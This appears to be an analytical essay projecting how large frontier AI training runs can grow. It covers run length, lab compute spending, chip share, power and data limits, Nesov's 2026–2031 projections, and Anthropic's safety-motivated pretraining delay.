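A developer could also train for a year or more instead of three months, but its methods would be out of date by the end. Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year and the developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. An 18-month run has to start a year before a 6-month run on the same cluster. The shorter run does a third of the arithmetic with methods three times as efficient, so the two models would be about equally good, but the shorter run leaves the cluster free for the first year.

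If methods and hardware together improve by a factor of g each year, the effective compute of a run that lasts L years and ends on a fixed date is proportional to L × g^(−L). This is largest when L = 1/ln(g).

| Yearly improvement while the developer waits | g | Best length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Methods twofold | 2 | 17 months |
| Methods threefold | 3 | 11 months |
| Methods threefold, cluster threefold | 9 | 5.5 months |
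| Methods tenfold, cluster threefold | 30 | 3.5 months |

Faster progress makes the best run shorter. The last row is close to the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI reportedly spent on GPT-4. The formula assumes that the developer can't change its methods or chips after the first day, which is too strict. With continued pretraining, it can bring in better data or move to newer chips partway through, and release a model along the way. Changing the design of the network is much harder. Long runs also delay what the developer learns from the result, a drawback that Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* mentions for reinforcement learning (RL). Longer runs might multiply training compute by another two or three, but they can't sustain growth year after year, so continued growth has to come from more chips, which cost money.

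### What the laboratories spend

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, which has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

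Two more years at that rate would take Anthropic's annual spending from about $40 billion to $640 billion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies together expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, and that even this wasn't enough to meet demand for compute. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend up to about $740 billion, according to Fortune. Some of this money pays for leases and power contracts that won't supply compute until later.

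Investors have so far been willing to fund the growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic's expansion in August and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, although the largest laboratories' plans cost far more than their profits. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. If its spending keeps growing fourfold, that sum would cover about one year of compute.

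Compute does not grow in proportion to spending, because its price changes. AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, but the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Anthropic may also be paying well above the usual price for Colossus 1.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Josh You's main argument about future growth, which Epoch AI published in May 2026, starts from the fact that the leading laboratories use only part of the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold, so the two companies could keep growing faster than the industry by taking chips that would otherwise have gone to others. If both grew at OpenAI's pace from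 a combined share of 20 percent, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's chip supply.

Epoch AI's later estimates support the starting share fairly well. They give the two companies 18 percent of the world's operating computing power if new chips take three months to install, or 24 percent if they take six. You's claim that the five best-equipped laboratories together had less than half is less certain, because their estimated share was 38 percent with three-month installation but 51 percent with six-month.

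The growth rates matter more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the past year's growth in 8-bit computing capacity at 2.6-fold in November, below the threefold that You assumed. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold, not fourfold. Small changes in these rates move the date by years:

| Laboratories' growth a year | World's growth a year | Years for a 20 percent share to reach 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
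| 4-fold | 3-fold | 4.8 |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.2 |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 9.7 |

The slow case in the last row reaches the limit later only because the laboratories' compute is already growing more slowly. Fourfold growth does not last much beyond 2030 in any of these cases without a much larger chip industry.

You's argument concerns whole fleets of chips, but a single training run can grow faster than the fleet for a while. The 100,000 chips behind Astra, if they were GB200s, were equivalent to about 15 percent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI could enlarge its biggest run severalfold by diverting chips from serving customers and running experiments. That would reduce its revenue and research, which is probably why no laboratory is known to have tried it for long.

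By You's calculation, once the laboratories have most of the world's chips, fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. Even if investment only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8 percent of today's world output. You thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. That seems right, since the cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on the build-out.

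### Power and chip supply

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Outside forecasts give OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Nesov uses 3 to 4 gigawatts for the same date because he excludes the chips that cloud companies use to serve the laboratories' models to their own customers, since the laboratories can't train on those chips.

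Over the next two years, the power supply leaves room for much larger training runs. A run on 100,000 GB200s draws about 0.2 gigawatts, roughly a ninth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts in that time, the same share would be 1.3 gigawatts, more than six times as much. Growth would then be harder to sustain. Three more years of 2.5-fold annual growth would take OpenAI from 12 to 188 gigawatts, while the whole United States uses roughly 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. Better chips can replace some of this growth in power, but mainly for developers willing to train at low precision.

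Chip production does not yet limit the size of a single training run. Epoch AI counts 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks sold to date. At 72 chips per rack, Astra's 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks, or 3 percent of those sold. The shortage is in the total supply of chips, for which training competes with experiments and paying customers. You suspects that purchases by the two leading laboratories caused much of the rise in rental prices in early 2026.

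### Text for larger models

A larger run also needs more text, and the supply of human writing grows slowly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about 300 trillion tokens of public text were usable, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Nesov assumes that a laboratory can collect up to 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them from text and the rest from images, video and other media. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much data they have, and code and conversations from their customers could add to it.

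Mixture-of-experts models make the shortage worse. Their sparsity is the ratio of total to active parameters, so a model with 1 trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, has a sparsity of 10. At higher sparsity, a given compute budget is best used to train fewer active parameters on more tokens. Nesov puts the best ratio at 40 tokens per active parameter for a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token), 120 at a sparsity of 8, and 240 at a sparsity of 30. Under the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, a run of 2e28 FLOP would need about 365 trillion tokens for the dense model, 630 trillion at a sparsity of 8, and 900 trillion at a sparsity of 30.

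A developer can train on the same text several times. Nesov thinks four or five passes are plausible, which would stretch 200 trillion tokens to 800 trillion or more, though a model learns less from a repeated token than from a new one. The developer can also use a larger model than the usual ratio of parameters to training tokens implies, an approach supported by Vegesna and colleagues' experiments with fixed data.

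Synthetic text has no fixed limit, but generating it takes compute. A model with 1.3 trillion active parameters would need about 5.2e26 FLOP to write 200 trillion tokens, more than the 3e26 that Nesov now guesses for the first Fable 5. Synthetic text is probably most useful in mathematics and programming, where a program can discard wrong answers. On other subjects, a model mostly restates what it learned in training. Text is therefore a softer limit than power, because a developer that runs short of text can still use extra FLOP but gains less from them.

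### Nesov's projection to 2031

Before the December disclosures, Nesov combined these limits to project the largest model each year. He first estimated the power that one company could give to pretraining, starting at 0.3 gigawatts for the 2026 model. He then converted the power into a number of chips and the chips into FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic, 40 percent utilisation and three-month runs.

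He then divided the compute between parameters and tokens using the ratios above, with a sparsity of 8 until 2027 and 30 from 2028. When a run needed more than 200 trillion tokens, he made up the shortfall equally by repeating data and enlarging the model. The 2028 run, for example, needs 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the supply. The square root of 4.5 is 2.1, so the model trains on the text 2.1 times and has 2.1 times as many active parameters, 7.9 trillion instead of 3.7 trillion.

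| Year of model | Power for pretraining | Compute (8-bit FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3e27 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | under 1 |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6e27 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2e28 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 2.1 |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8e28 | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 2.9 |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1e29 | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 3.1 |
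| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2e29 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 3.9 |

He checked whether each model would fit in the memory of a few linked racks and still generate text at a reasonable speed. He estimated that the largest model that could do this would have 20 trillion parameters in 2026, 83 trillion in 2027 and 442 trillion in 2028, so from 2028 onwards pretraining compute is the constraint. He also estimated that a company could sell the 2028 model at $14 per million input tokens and $70 per million output tokens with a gross margin of 70 percent.

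This projection includes a slowdown, even though it looks extravagant. Compute grows about 15-fold in the two years to 2028, then 11-fold in the next three years. Growth over the whole period averages 2.8-fold a year, the same as from GPT-4 to Astra.

Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 weakened several inputs to Nesov's forecast. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov cut his estimate for the 2027 training run to about 1.5e27 FLOP in 16-bit precision and halved the ratio of tokens to active parameters at a sparsity of 8. He also lowered his figure for utilisation, which would raise the cost of serving the 2028 model by half or more. His figures for total power and the memory of future racks don't depend on the disclosures.

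The lower starting point also changes the 2028 row. If compute grows 3.3-fold from 2027, as before, the run takes 5e27 FLOP. If the best ratio of tokens to active parameters at a sparsity of 30 also halves, to 120, the run needs 316 trillion tokens and 2.6 trillion active parameters. That is now only 1.6 times the available text, so the model trains on the data 1.26 times and has about 3.3 trillion active parameters.

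| 2028 model | Original | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 2e28 FLOP (8-bit) | 5e27 FLOP (16-bit) |
| Active parameters | 7.9 trillion | 3.3 trillion |
| Total parameters | 240 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Passes through the data | 2.1 | 1.26 |

With a quarter of the compute, the shortage of text nearly disappears in 2028, and the model is less than half the size. The same correction is harder to apply to later rows. Nesov expects the 2029 run to use Rubin chips, whose throughput falls by a factor of 4.4 in 16-bit arithmetic. Staying with 16-bit and using half the hardware would reduce that run from 8e28 to about 9e27 FLOP, less than twice the recalculated figure for 2028. Developers will therefore have a strong reason to move to 8-bit training by 2029, if they haven't already.

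### Voluntary delay

A laboratory can also decide not to start a run it could afford. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the aim was to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to safety projects.

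Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He called the six-week delay substantial because the American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. He still thinks stopping completely is neither feasible nor desirable.

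The delay hardly affects how large the run can be. At fourfold annual growth, a company's compute increases by about 17 percent in six weeks, so a run that starts in January could be slightly larger than one that started in November. Anthropic can use the chips in the meantime for experiments, customers or more RL on existing models. Moving 100 people to safety probably slows capabilities work more than the later start does, at least while they stay there. Outsiders would find either change hard to verify, because a cluster draws power and gives off heat whatever job it runs.

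Amodei also wants laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Such a law could limit the size of training runs for much longer than one company's promise could, because competitors can ignore the promise.

### What slower growth in compute would do

AI progress would continue even if training compute grew more slowly. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 percent of overall progress to better algorithms, and the rest to more training compute and more spending on data. If the largest training run stopped growing and everything else continued as before, progress might slow by up to 20 to 40 percent. The slowdown could be somewhat greater, because some algorithmic improvements, such as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, grow with the size of the run.

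Recent experience also suggests that progress is only loosely tied to compute. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell about seven times faster after early 2026, which no plausible increase in compute alone explains. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects that capabilities could improve faster still as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

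But researchers need chips to find better algorithms. Under Tadepalli's formula for software progress, if labour quadruples and research compute stays the same, progress speeds up 2.1-fold instead of fourfold. Much of the new labour is AI, which also needs chips, so a chip shortage would reduce both labour and research compute.

The effect of the slowdown therefore depends on whether it limits only the largest runs or the whole supply of chips. A cap on run size would free some chips for experiments. If final runs take 10 percent of a laboratory's research compute, moving that share to experiments would increase the compute for experiments by 11 percent, which by Tadepalli's formula would speed up progress in methods by about 5 percent. A slowdown in the whole supply would hold back experiments, RL, synthetic data and new pretraining runs.

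Even that would take years to have its full effect. You points out that the stock of chips keeps growing when investment is flat, because each year's purchases add to it. Suppose the world's stock has just tripled in a year, spending then stays constant, chips improve by 30 percent a year and nobody retires old ones. The stock would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third.
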